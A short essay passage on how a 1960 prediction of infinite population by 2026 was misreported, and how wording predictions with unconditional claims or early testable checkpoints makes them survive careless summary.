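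The date's worst effect may have been to make everyone think of November 2026 as the time to check the prediction, when the answer had already been obvious for decades. A headline such as "Population growth must pass 2% by 1980 to stay on course for doomsday" would have prompted reporters to check the figures again while they could still learn something from the test.

An author who wants attention can also choose wording that stays true when summarized carelessly. "If growth continues as before, population will be infinite in 2026" becomes false if an editor removes the condition, as happened. "Growth cannot continue as before until 2035" makes nearly the same point with no condition to remove, though it is less funny and would probably not have prompted a call from the BBC 66 years later.
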